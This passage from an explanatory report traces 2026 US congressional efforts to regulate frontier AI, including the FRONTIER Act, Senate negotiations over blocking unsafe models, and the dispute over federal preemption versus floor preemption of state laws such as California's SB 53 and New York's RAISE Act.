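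The line between developing and offering a model is hard to draw. SB 243 requires operators to prevent harmful content about suicide. A company can do this by adding a filter to the finished chatbot, which seems to be part of offering the model, or by changing how it trains the model, which seems to be part of developing it. The Future of Privacy Forum expected similar uncertainty for any law that affects a model's design before release.

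The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought the preemption clause made it harmful on balance.

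Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan explains that the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The clause targeted SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, so AB 2013 would probably survive. The government could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. The consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, supported this one, according to *ICYMI*, also from Trahan's office.

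In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill of their own by September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, the company could challenge the decision in court, and the bill would override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text and were still arguing about who would run the safety tests.

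A power to block releases resembles the licence proposed in 2023, though it would apply to far fewer companies. Cruz's presence among the negotiators is striking, because he complained in 2023 that the FTC had no business regulating the data and code behind AI.

On 16 September a coalition including groups as different as Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate's leaders. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that leaves states free to go further.

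Trahan moved towards that last demand on 19 November, with a new outline of the FRONTIER Act based on "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. The same day, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, the co-author of the 2023 bill on training data, published an outline of another bipartisan safety bill, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

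### One rulebook or fifty

Supporters of preemption argue that a chatbot is the same product in every state, and that a small company cannot afford lawyers for fifty versions of the rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity, so it is weak evidence for anyone who doubts either assumption.

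Trahan's office has a better argument, that few states could build the team of experts its June draft would have funded at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The draft would have given the center $100 million a year, up from $15 million. State attorneys general could still have enforced the federal rules, so a passive administration in Washington would not have ended enforcement.

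Opponents answer that the states have acted and Congress rarely has. Carson objected that the June draft turned a regulatory floor into a ceiling. If a new danger appeared in the second year, a state could not respond by regulating how companies develop models, even if Congress did nothing. Congress has enacted neither the Blumenthal-Hawley framework nor a general privacy law since 2023, which supports his concern about congressional inaction.

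The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is also strongest for the chatbot bills, where the House bill would do least. These bills differ on age checks, parental consent and who can sue, and they also affect small developers. The FRONTIER Act would preserve state laws that protect minors, so most of these differences would remain. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, by contrast, apply to a few very large companies and closely resemble each other. A company that can report to New York within 72 hours can also meet California's 15-day deadline.

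A federal floor would also be hard to apply in some cases. If Congress adopted the 15-day deadline from the June draft, New York's 72-hour deadline would survive as the more protective rule, and a state with a 30-day deadline would lose it. But a state might require reports within 24 hours and define incidents so narrowly that companies almost never had to file one. Someone would have to decide whether that law protects people more or less than the federal one, and companies would presumably sue over the question.

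By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these bills, and Trahan had not released the full text of her revision. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it lapses, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority. The state laws continue to apply until Congress acts.
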